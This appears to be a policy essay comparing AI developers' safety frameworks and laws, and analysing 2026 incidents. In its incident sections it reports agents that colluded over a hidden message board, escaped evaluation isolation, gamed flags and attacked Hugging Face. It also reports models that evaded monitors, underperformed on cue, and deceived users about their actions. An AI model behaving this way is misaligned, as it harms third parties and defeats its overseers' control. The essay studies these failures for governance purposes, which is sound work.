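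The Code also exempts a model from its security commitments if anyone can already download a more capable one. The reasoning is that a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker model. But this means a single open release can remove the duty to protect many other models.

Companies must also list possible systemic risks beyond the four dangers and include open-ended tests that might reveal unexpected behaviour. These requirements are the Code's best protection against a danger that nobody has listed, but they are also the hardest to enforce, because the AI Office can't easily show that a company should have thought of a particular risk.

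Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Cohere, IBM and Mistral AI were among the companies that signed the whole Code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign any of it, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. No large Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories. The European Commission (2025) says that companies can rely on the safety chapter to comply with the Act. Meta has the same legal duties but must show in another way that it meets them.

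Five of the signatories to the safety chapter (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon) had no category for manipulation in the frameworks compared earlier, but by signing they agreed to assess it.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to frontier model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, who must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

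The incident also has to involve the model giving expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, escaping the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight. In the last case, the act must be a cyberattack or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

This list is narrower than the EU's. It doesn't include manipulation, so using a model to swing an election would not count unless it also led to one of the listed harms. The wording on cyberattacks seems to exclude attacks in which a criminal directs the model at every step. Because the damage must come from one incident, thousands of small scams do not count, however much they cost in total.

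When Anthropic endorsed the bill in 2025, it listed the other main duties. A developer must publish a summary of its risk assessment before it releases a powerful new model, report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and give the state confidential summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. The law also protects whistleblowers and allows fines for companies that break the commitments in their frameworks.

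California lets each developer write its own safety commitments. The framework has to describe the company's thresholds, tests, safeguards and use of outside evaluators, but the law doesn't say where a threshold should be or when a company must hold back a model. A company can comply by following even a weak framework, and a more ambitious one increases its legal risk because it has more commitments to break. Every company therefore has a reason to leave its most ambitious commitments out of the framework it files.

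Enforcement is also uncertain. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argues that the law has no systematic way of checking whether companies keep their commitments. The state would have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and its attorney general's suspicions. ARI campaigns for AI regulation, so it has an interest in a stronger law, but the criticism seems correct. SB 53 requires companies to describe how they use outside evaluators, but it doesn't require an independent audit.

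New York's RAISE Act is now very similar to California's law. Its original version concerned harm to at least 100 people, but lawmakers amended it to follow California's definition and its requirement for a published framework. Like California, New York lets companies set their own thresholds. The main differences are in supervision. Under New York's act, developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them.

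### OpenAI's two documents

OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026. It serves as the framework California requires and as the public summary of the one OpenAI must give the EU. OpenAI also kept its Preparedness Framework, so it now has two accounts of which dangers matter.

| Subject | Preparedness Framework, version 2 | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Severe harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage, from one incident |
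| Cyberattacks | High and Critical thresholds | Tiers 2 and 3, in almost the same words |
| Biological and chemical weapons | High and Critical thresholds | Tiers 2 and 3, in almost the same words |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Research Category | Part of CBRN, but the upper tiers describe only biological and chemical threats |
| Manipulation | Not listed | Listed, with no description of any tier |
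| Self-improvement | Tracked Category | Part of loss of control |
| Deception and evading oversight | Research Categories, without thresholds | Part of loss of control, with exploratory tiers |
| Models still in development | Safeguards required at Critical | Development may continue if the remaining risk is acceptable |
| Competitors with weaker safeguards | OpenAI may lower its own under certain conditions | No such provision |

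The list of dangers in OpenAI's newer document comes from the law. OpenAI uses the EU's four categories and defines cyber offence almost exactly as the Code does. Its definition of loss of control combines the Code's phrase about being unable to direct, modify or shut down a model with California's list of crimes. For weapons and cyberattacks, however, OpenAI kept its existing wording for the High and Critical thresholds and renamed the levels Tier 2 and Tier 3.

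This is a little odd, because the two documents define severe harm so differently. OpenAI lowered its definition of harm but not its thresholds, even though an attack that does $1 billion of damage should usually take a less capable model than one that does hundreds of billions. For cyberattacks, its lowest tier includes models that give material help to active operations with known methods, and one of its examples is a coordinated campaign against multiple organisations. A large enough campaign of that kind could conceivably exceed California's limit without the model reaching Tier 2.

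OpenAI's partial answer is that it considers the probability of harm as well as the scale, and a model at the lowest tier might make a billion-dollar attack only slightly more likely. But it doesn't publish its estimates, so readers can't tell whether this explains why the thresholds stayed the same.

#### Manipulation without a measurable tier

OpenAI's treatment of manipulation seems to fall short of what it agreed to in Europe. Manipulation is one of the four named dangers for which the Code requires measurable risk tiers; companies may use other criteria only for dangers outside those four. OpenAI describes its approach to manipulation as exploratory, and its section on manipulation mentions a risk tier but never defines one. It also says it estimates the severity and probability of the other three dangers but is still at an early stage with this one.

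OpenAI's public document is a summary, so the version it gives the AI Office may contain more detail. The company still prefers monitoring after release to testing beforehand, as it did when it dropped persuasion in 2025. The EU has put manipulation back on one of OpenAI's lists, but there is little sign so far that this has changed how the company handles the danger.

#### Tiers for loss of control

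The Code has had more effect on loss of control, where OpenAI previously had thresholds only for self-improvement. A model now reaches Tier 2 if it is about as useful as a human expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read its chain of thought. It reaches Tier 3 if it outperforms the best experts on most complex projects and monitoring can no longer reliably rule out that it is escaping human control.

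These tiers cover much of what Google DeepMind's framework lost when Level 2 was removed. They also narrow the gap OpenAI left by tying its misalignment safeguards to hacking ability. But each tier combines skill at ordinary work with skill at deception. If a tier requires both, a model that deceived its monitors perfectly but did mediocre work would stay at Tier 1. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, apart from the parts about self-improvement, and says they may change substantially.

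Astra would be a good test case for the new tiers. When told to underperform, it can do so undetected, which resembles the deceptive half of Tier 2. Whether it does this reliably enough, across enough kinds of test, is a matter of judgement.

#### Which one decides?

The Preparedness Framework appears to govern OpenAI's most important decisions, and the newer legal framework refers readers to it for details of how OpenAI approves releases. In September, OpenAI cited the Preparedness Framework's Critical threshold to justify its restrictions on Astra. The Preparedness Framework also covers models in development, while the legal one mainly covers released models and applies to internal use only in some cases, where a model might get around oversight.

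California can fine OpenAI for breaking its Frontier Governance Framework, because the company has named that document as its framework under SB 53. OpenAI must also publish material changes to it, with its reasons, within 30 days. The state would probably have a much weaker case if OpenAI failed to supply the safeguards that its separate Preparedness Framework requires during development.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Frontier Governance Framework could conflict if the company used its competitor clause. Suppose a rival released a model with Critical cyber capabilities and poor safeguards, and OpenAI decided to relax its own safeguards. The Preparedness Framework might allow this, but the Frontier Governance Framework would still require OpenAI to find the remaining risk acceptable, and its criteria for this do not include the rival's behaviour. On paper the stricter rule should prevail,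 but OpenAI interprets both frameworks, and its Safety Advisory Group advises on both.

### Anthropic's compliance framework

Anthropic was the first major developer to explain how it would comply with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). It published a Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025 and said its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain a voluntary statement of best practice.

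According to Anthropic's announcement, the compliance framework covers cyber offence, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, sabotage by AI and loss of control, and sets out tiers for evaluating models against them. Anthropic's better-known Responsible Scaling Policy has no threshold for cyber offence or for nuclear and radiological threats, so anyone who read only that policy would get the wrong idea of what the company evaluates.

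The announcement didn't mention manipulation. Anthropic wrote the document with California's law in mind, whose definition doesn't include manipulation, while OpenAI wrote its own for both California and the EU. The two companies' lists may therefore differ because of the laws each was trying to satisfy, with little to do with their views on manipulation. Anthropic has the same commitment as OpenAI under the EU's Code, and may meet it in a document for the AI Office.

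Anthropic praised SB 53 because it would ensure that safety commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later". Two months afterwards, the company openly dropped its unconditional promise to pause. The law did little to prevent this because the promise was in Anthropic's voluntary policy. SB 53 only makes it harder to abandon commitments that a company chooses to put in its compliance framework, and Anthropic still decides when to delay a model mainly under its voluntary policy.

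### Proposals for a common standard

Since September 2026, governments and developers have proposed several ways to make more of this uniform. The first was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Donald Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee responsible for safety. If all six follow through, their arrangements for checking decisions will be more similar, though the auditors may be checking those decisions against six different sets of thresholds. The accord has no legal force. Amodei welcomed it but argued that one company backing out of its voluntary commitments is enough to endanger the public, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

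Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, has argued for an international body comparable to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The new body would monitor the most dangerous AI projects and could hold companies in different countries to the same rules. Nuclear inspectors can weigh uranium and measure how enriched it is, but an AI body would first need an agreed way to measure how capable a model is.

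#### OpenAI's measure of capability

OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, that the industry limit how far AI can surpass human abilities and raise the limit as safeguards improve. A company would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient before its models passed each agreed level of capability. For the first level, it would have to show that it could still monitor its models reliably.

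To place these levels, OpenAI suggested using perplexity alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower score is better. If the model gives probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on to the N pieces of text that actually come next, its score is:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

A model's perplexity is 4 if it always gives the correct next piece a probability of one in four, and 2 if that probability is always one in two.

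The measure is attractive because a company can calculate it for any language model without first deciding which danger to worry about, and it keeps changing after a model has answered every question on an ordinary benchmark correctly. But scores from different companies are hard to compare, partly because models divide text into different pieces. Suppose one model treats a word as a single piece and gives it a probability of one in four, while another splits the word in half and gives each half a probability of one in two. Both gave the whole word the same probability, yet the first scores 4 and the second scores 2. Evaluators could correct for this by calculating the score per letter, but they would also need every company to use the same texts and to show that its model had not been trained on them.

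InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that scores are hard to compare between laboratories and that perplexity misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. The second problem is serious because reasoning accounts for much of what recent models can do. Two models could have the same perplexity even if only one could plan a long cyberattack. OpenAI has published its own scores over time, but it calculated them on internal code that outsiders can't check.

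OpenAI also leaves open who would enforce the limits and what governments would do. It wants the standards to allow for different technical approaches and accepts that interpreting them will require "some degree of judgment", according to Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*. That is realistic, but the current frameworks already differ most on matters of judgement. The proposal would give companies a common schedule for proving that they are safe, and perhaps a common test of monitoring, but it would do much less to settle what counts as sufficient proof.

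#### Amodei's five rules

Amodei published his own proposal on the same day. He wants the United States to pass a law with five parts, which Gupta, in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, summarised for the Hindustan Times:

- Companies would assess the risks before they train or deploy a powerful model, including for internal use.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models and could block unsafe ones.
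- Independent evaluators would work inside each company with the same kind of access as employees.
- A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build a better one.
- Companies could not train or deploy more capable models until their safety measures had caught up.

The second and fifth rules would change the most, because the four leading developers' frameworks currently let no outsider stop a release. A regulator with that power would have to apply its own threshold, and companies would soon learn it. The first and third rules would mainly make the evidence more comparable.

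Of the five, only the waiting period has a number. Amodei compares it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor because it would limit how fast AI could improve itself. If each new model could build its successor instantly, a 90-day wait would allow about four generations a year and a 60-day wait about six. The 14-day wait Anthropic is trying out would allow 26. Training also takes time, so the actual numbers would be lower, but the voluntary version is still much weaker than the one Amodei wants in law.

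A waiting period also doesn't depend on anyone having the right threat model, because it gives testers time to notice problems they had not expected. A threshold for biological weapons, by contrast, only helps with biological weapons. Somebody would still have to decide which models are powerful enough to need the wait, and 90 days may not be enough to find abilities that a model hides well.

Amodei would make federal law a minimum and let states go further. Companies would also remain liable for harm even if they had followed the rules, InfoCom reports. Anthropic similarly argued in a June proposal that Congress should override state laws only if it passes a federal regime at least as strong as the measures the company recommends. These provisions would deliberately preserve some differences. For example, New York could require a threshold for manipulation without waiting for Congress to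 classify manipulation as a catastrophic risk.

Some critics think all of this is too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). A ban would be the most uniform rule, since no company could argue that its safeguards justified an exception. But regulators would still have to determine which models people can't control, and they would face the same measurement problems that have kept developers from agreeing on a threshold for loss of control.

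## What the incidents of 2026 showed about the frameworks

The proposals for common rules came after months in which models repeatedly escaped the environments where their developers were testing or training them. These incidents are a rough test of the frameworks. OpenAI's framework has thresholds for cyberattacks and Anthropic's has none, so if such thresholds prevent accidents, OpenAI should have done better than Anthropic.

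### The attack on Hugging Face

The largest incident began in July 2026, when OpenAI ran ExploitGym, a safety test in which a model has to exploit a software flaw and bring back a hidden code, called a flag, as proof. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access. Some of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 had never been solved by any of the company's models.

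Agents that got stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat. They used a shared store of software packages to exchange messages, exploited a previously unknown flaw in the store to reach the internet, and found login details that users of other services had left exposed. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

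OpenAI let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigate on its premises. According to their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, and about 700 of those 1,200 took part in the attack. One agent started the main board, and more than 50 others joined within a few hours.

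The agents soon worked out how to generate the flags without solving the tasks. But they expected the automated scorer to check how the flags had been obtained, and METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores. Some agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and refused to join. One agent had similar doubts but went ahead after another posted "GO" on the board.

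### Which threshold covered it?

OpenAI does not mention the Preparedness Framework in its main public account of the incident, and it is hard to find a threshold that applied. The obvious category is cybersecurity, where OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, at High. A High rating requires safeguards only before release, while a Critical rating also requires them during development.

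The other model, which caused most of the damage, was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. The duty before release therefore never applied to it, and the duty during development would have applied only if OpenAI had rated it Critical.

The model arguably should have been rated Critical, since a model can reach that level by carrying out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal. OpenAI concludes in its technical report that agents working together can now successfully attack hardened production environments. Nobody had given these agents the goal of attacking Hugging Face. But the attack took hundreds of agents, some with far more computing power for reasoning than OpenAI's customers can use, and exposed login details helped them. The rating describes a model, and it is unclear how much of the attack one agent could have carried out alone.

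The incident also exposed a problem with testing a model first and adding safeguards afterwards. To measure the most a model can do, OpenAI switches off the classifiers that block dangerous cyber requests, since a test with them on would partly measure the classifiers. This is sensible, but the model then has the fewest restrictions when its developer knows least about its abilities, and safety depends mostly on the isolation of the test environment.

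OpenAI had already identified the danger. Two of the Research Categories in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, long-range autonomy and undermining safeguards, describe much of what the agents did, but neither has a threshold that the agents could have crossed. The company's legal framework came closer to covering the incidents because OpenAI applies it to some internal uses, though its tiers for evading oversight are mostly exploratory.

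### Where the monitoring had not applied

According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI was already using monitors before July to read models' chain of thought in many of its training runs and most of its internal coding agents. The company considered this work the riskiest because those models had access to tools and sensitive systems. It did not run the monitors on the ExploitGym evaluations. Constantin reported that Jakub Pachocki attributed this to the company having underestimated what the model could do.

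OpenAI had also left out protections that it uses when customers run its models, such as standing instructions to stay within bounds and a second model that reviews risky actions. When it later ran ExploitGym with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses, the models' tendency to attack the surrounding infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100.

More monitoring might not have been enough, because people had already received warnings. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises them as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. The technical report gives the sequence:

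- In late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and to the improvised message board, but the staff on call advised that they did not need to stop the run.
- On 5 July responders found that agents had gained administrator access to the package store. They took it offline and added new restrictions.
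- On 7 July OpenAI restarted its cyber evaluations. Agents had a new message board running the next day.

OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for the response in early July did not know about the board or understand what it meant. OpenAI didn't link its agents to the Hugging Face breach until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

When OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through its new monitoring system, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today. This is encouraging, but OpenAI had improved its monitoring with the incident in mind, and a replay can't show what the people who received the alert would have done. The responders on 27 June had an alert and a correct explanation of it, and still let the run continue. OpenAI now expects its staff to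 pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

### Incidents at Anthropic and elsewhere

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic found evidence that its own models had breached real systems during evaluations, The Free Press Journal reported. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), the models were Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model, and the evaluations were misconfigured and dated back to April.

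OpenAI's agents broke out through previously unknown flaws, while at Anthropic the test setup was at least partly at fault. But in both cases the company was measuring hacking ability, and a model got into systems that had nothing to do with the test. OpenAI's cyber thresholds gave it no visible advantage here.

METR has documented dozens more cases of misbehaving agents across all the major AI developers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. These cases show that the problem is common, but each company would have to explain what went wrong in its own cases to show whether Google's and Meta's safeguards failed in the same way as OpenAI's. The October incident at Epoch AI can't show this for Google, because its link to Argon is unconfirmed.

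#### Irregular's role

Some of the incidents may share a cause outside the developers. Irregular is a contractor that tests models for AI companies. If one contractor builds a faulty test environment and several developers use it, their models could all reach the internet by mistake, however different the developers' frameworks are.

This doesn't explain the Hugging Face attack, which began in OpenAI's own research environment. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that OpenAI later said incidents involving Irregular and the UK AI Security Institute were separate from the attack. This second-hand report, published on a personal website, does not establish whether Irregular ran the tests in which Anthropic's, Google's or Meta's models gained unauthorised access. Until the companies' own accounts settle this, it would be a mistake to count those breaches as separate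 failures or to blame them all on one contractor.

#### Three more cases at OpenAI

OpenAI also had problems outside its cyber evaluations. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that, in limited internal use, failed in ways the pre-deployment tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access.

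On 20 September an OpenAI research model in training reached the internet through a misconfigured part of the network. Isolation had failed again, two months after the company began to strengthen it, but this time the monitors were running. Business Today reports that they flagged the breach within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to the Chinese technology site IT Home.

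In the third case, OpenAI withdrew GPT-6.1 Astra before release, after internal tests showed that it was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and had not done. The model also took actions without asking the user's permission. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, praised OpenAI for the decision and for being open about it. Sam Altman called the withdrawal part of the normal course of business, since users would not have liked the model.

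#### The cases against the frameworks

The table sets these cases against the provision that came closest to covering each one.

| Case | What happened | Closest provision | Did it trigger? | What changed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face, July | About 700 agents attacked another company's systems during a cyber evaluation | Cybersecurity thresholds | GPT-5.6 Sol was at High, but the wider duties during development begin at Critical | Training pauses, stronger isolation, monitoring of evaluations |
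| OpenAI, long-running model, disclosed in July | New kinds of failure during internal use | Long-range autonomy, a Research Category | No threshold to cross | Paused access, new tests and monitoring |
| OpenAI, research model, 20 September | A model in training reached the internet | Safeguards during development, if the model was Critical | Unclear; the new monitoring raised the alarm | An 11-day halt for the most capable models |
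| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra, September | More deception and unauthorised action in tests | Safeguards against misaligned actions at the Critical cyber level | Unclear; Altman called it a normal decision | OpenAI cancelled the release |
| Anthropic, disclosed in July | Models breached three organisations during evaluations | Misaligned systems in high-stakes settings | No cyber threshold to cross | Paused some evaluations and training |

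No published threshold clearly forced the company to act in any of the five cases. People or a monitor detected a problem, and managers then decided how to respond. The frameworks may have helped indirectly, because they are part of why these companies employ people to run such tests. But a reader who had only the two companies' frameworks could not have predicted most of these responses.

Five cases from two companies are too few to rank the frameworks, and the companies chose what to disclose. A developer that monitors its models closely will also find more incidents than one that doesn't, so OpenAI's longer list is not evidence that its models are worse behaved. Outside scrutiny only partly solves these problems. METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read about 1,300 very long transcripts. OpenAI set the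 dates they could examine, and their remit excluded the earlier incidents in training and OpenAI's own response.

The two sets of breaches also happened in tests with safeguards lowered, so they provide little evidence of how often a customer's model would do the same. They are better evidence of what happens inside a developer. Of the five cases, the long-running model's failures are the closest to ordinary use, because OpenAI's employees were using the model for their work.

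### Many agents acting together

The thresholds that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta have published describe what a model can do or contribute to. They do not explicitly address a large group of agents that share discoveries and divide up work. Anthropic's threshold for misaligned systems may be broad enough to include such a group, but judging by the text, Anthropic did not have one in mind.

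This is a serious gap, because the agents together reached milestones they could not have reached alone, according to METR. Some risked failing their own task by running experiments to gather information for the others. One agent sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active.

Running many agents also makes rare behaviour likely. Suppose, with invented figures, that each agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting a message board. A tester who watches 100 agents has about a 1 per cent chance of seeing it happen. A company that runs 20,000 agents has about an 86 per cent chance of getting at least one board, and after that other agents only have to find it. Making the behaviour a hundred times rarer would reduce the company's chance to about 2 per cent. An evaluation of one agent at a time could therefore be accurate and still not reveal the danger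 of running thousands.

The closest thing to a relevant provision is TC260's advice to give every agent its own identity and limited permissions. OpenAI's agents had built their first message board using a shared login for the package store. However, TC260 published that version in September 2026, after the attack, so it may have been responding to events. Separate identities might not have been enough, because after OpenAI removed the shared login from new work in early July, the agents rebuilt the board with requests that needed no login.

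OpenAI has now added the idea to its thinking about threats. In the technical report, it calls the attack the first known case of an "automated agent collective" acting offensively without authorisation. It advises other organisations to stop assuming that a sophisticated attack needs continuous human direction, and to use several independent defences that a group of agents would have to defeat all at once. This is good advice, but it concerns attackers from outside. A framework would still need a rule for the developer's own agents, such as requiring a test that runs thousands of them together before anyone decides how dangerous the model is.

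### Pauses and new rules

OpenAI's first response was to shut down ExploitGym and then stop all training and use of the research model and of models derived from it. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer.

The new rules cover the stage the old ones missed. Since August, OpenAI has required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. When it could no longer rule out that Astra was Critical, it extended the requirement to every use of Astra with tools. Here the framework did make a difference, since OpenAI added protections during development because of a possible Critical rating, before it had finished assessing the model.

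The company also concluded that the framework was too narrow. It wants an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the Preparedness Framework, and plans to bring monitoring, alignment and security together across training and deployment. The revised document is also meant to account for the environment a model runs in, as Shanghai AI Laboratory's method already does. That consideration would have been relevant in July, when the same model was far more dangerous without its usual protections.

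OpenAI's guidelines on safety cases, from late September, are more concrete. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, they ask developers to:

- clean training data so that models do not earn rewards for cheating;
- use models from the training run itself to attack the test environment and look for gaps;
- keep records of agents' activity that nobody can alter later;
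- set limits on how often a model may recognise that it is being tested, beyond which training stops;
- pause a run automatically when a serious alert goes out.

Several of these match particular failures in July. For instance, OpenAI found that training had rewarded models for probing their environment and improvising ways to communicate, which probably made both behaviors more common. But the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and has not yet said how strong one must be before training may continue.

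By November OpenAI was describing a fuller system in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Under this system, a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and again before release. During training, when OpenAI trusts the model least, it relies mostly on isolation and monitoring. Later, when the model has wider access, the company relies more on the model's alignment. Teams of its strongest models continuously try to break out of the training environment so that staff can find the gaps first. The company's Safety Advisory Group may review the decisions, so they stay within the company.

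Anthropic also stopped some work, announcing in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Anthropic said its later six-week training delay was unrelated to any security incident, according to InfoCom, which cited TechCrunch's coverage.

### Are the companies closer together?

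Before July, Anthropic and OpenAI put most of their visible safeguards between the model and the public. Since then, both have halted evaluations and training because of what a model might do inside the company or during a test. Each has also held back new models, although the companies gave different reasons for Anthropic's November pause and OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-6.1 Astra.

Mowshowitz reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It could give them a common rule for testing dangerous models, so that an incident at one developer would lead to a repair at all three. A common rule would be particularly useful if they share contractors.

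The written commitments have changed less. Despite its pauses, Anthropic has not added a cyber threshold or changed its conditions for a mandatory delay. OpenAI's new requirements are stricter than anything in version 2 of its framework, but the company set them itself and can change them. When OpenAI defended its September halt, it complained that it had to make such choices without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. Those laboratories also cannot tell whether OpenAI's standards are comparable to theirs until it publishes its rewritten framework.

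## Whether the threat models are independent

A joint standards body can spread a fix from one developer to the others, but only after someone notices the danger. A dozen frameworks give the industry more chances to notice it than one would, as long as the developers don't all overlook the same dangers. Two developers' threat models are independent if one developer is no more likely to miss a danger when the other has missed it.

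Different wording doesn't prove that threat models are independent. OpenAI and Google DeepMind word their cyber thresholds very differently, yet Anterola and colleagues concluded that OpenAI's High level and Google DeepMind's single threshold describe roughly the same harm. Comparing the companies' documents also can't reveal a route to catastrophe that neither company has thought of.

### The arithmetic of a shared miss

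In the 1980s, engineers hoped to make critical software safer by having separate teams write versions of the same program and taking a majority vote of their outputs. Eckhardt and Lee's *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985) worked out how much of the benefit remains if some inputs are harder to handle than others.

They imagined a large population of programmers who might write the program. For each input, they defined θ (theta) as the share of that population whose programs would get it wrong. For safety frameworks, θ would be the chance that a framework misses a given danger. It would be low for a danger that everyone discusses, such as helping a novice build a biological weapon, and high for an obscure one.

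If two companies work separately, they both miss a danger with probability θ × θ. The average over all dangers is:

P(both miss) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

Here E means the average across dangers, and the variance, Var(θ), measures how much θ differs between dangers. The first term is the answer under independence, and the true figure can't be lower because a variance is never negative. Eckhardt and Lee proved that the two figures are equal only if θ is the same for every input, apart from inputs that never occur.

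Suppose a framework misses 20 per cent of dangers on average. If every danger were equally easy to miss, two frameworks would both miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, or 4 per cent, of them. Now suppose half of the dangers are hard to spot, with θ = 0.35, and the other half are easy, with θ = 0.05. The average is still 0.2, but the chance that both frameworks miss a danger is:

(0.35² + 0.05²) / 2 = 0.0625

The variance accounts for the extra 0.0225. If one company has missed a danger, the chance that a second has missed it too is 31 per cent rather than 20, because a danger that one company has missed is more likely to be one of the hard ones.

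The companies in this example never spoke to each other, and copying would increase the overlap. If the second company adopts the first one's list half of the time and otherwise works alone, both miss a danger about 13 per cent of the time, more than three times as often as if their misses were independent. Adding frameworks doesn't help with dangers that nobody in the field can see. If θ is 1 for one danger in ten, every framework will miss that tenth, whether there are two frameworks or a hundred.

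The nine developers' lists compared earlier provide real data for a rough calculation. Their entries can be grouped into four dangers: weapons, cyberattacks, AI research with loss of control, and manipulation. One company omits weapons, one omits cyberattacks, three omit AI research and loss of control, and seven omit manipulation. On average, a third of the companies omit each danger. If omissions were independent, a random pair of companies would both omit a random danger about one time in nine. The actual figure is one in six, or 24 of the 144 possible combinations of a pair and a danger.

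The calculation covers only four dangers, which is too few to prove much, and some companies left a danger out on purpose. It also can't include a danger that all nine companies missed, so it probably understates how much they overlook the same dangers.

### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

The classic evidence that separate work doesn't lead to independent mistakes comes from Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program from the same specification, and told them not to discuss the project with each other. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment, and then ran on a million more. The researchers checked the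 answers against those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99 per cent of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times as many as their individual failure rates would imply if the failures were independent. On two of those tests, eight programs failed. The test statistic was 100.51, far above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99 per cent confidence level.

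About half of the 45 faults appeared in two or more programs, and the shared faults occurred across both universities. Four students, for instance, assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not after a computer has rounded the numbers. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone, or that testing removes individual slips and leaves the misconceptions people share. They didn't blame the specification, which researchers had already debugged in an earlier experiment.

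If the second suggestion is right, outside reviewers of safety frameworks would be good at catching one company's unusual mistakes, but much worse at catching a mistake that is common in their own field.

Knight and Leveson did not conclude that writing several versions was useless, and a recent repetition of their experiment supports them. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the same specification to AI coding agents running on models from several companies and collected 48 programs in three programming languages. At least two programs failed together on 429 tests, compared with an expected 115. Even so, taking a majority vote within groups of three programs reduced the average number of failures per million tests from 387 to 131. Of the 17,296 possible groups, 11,844 never failed.

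A group of programs can therefore be much better than one program even if their failures are far from independent. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) similarly found, in their review *Modelling software design diversity*, clear evidence that using several designs brings some gain, but no agreement about how much, because it is hard to measure how strongly the failures depend on each other.

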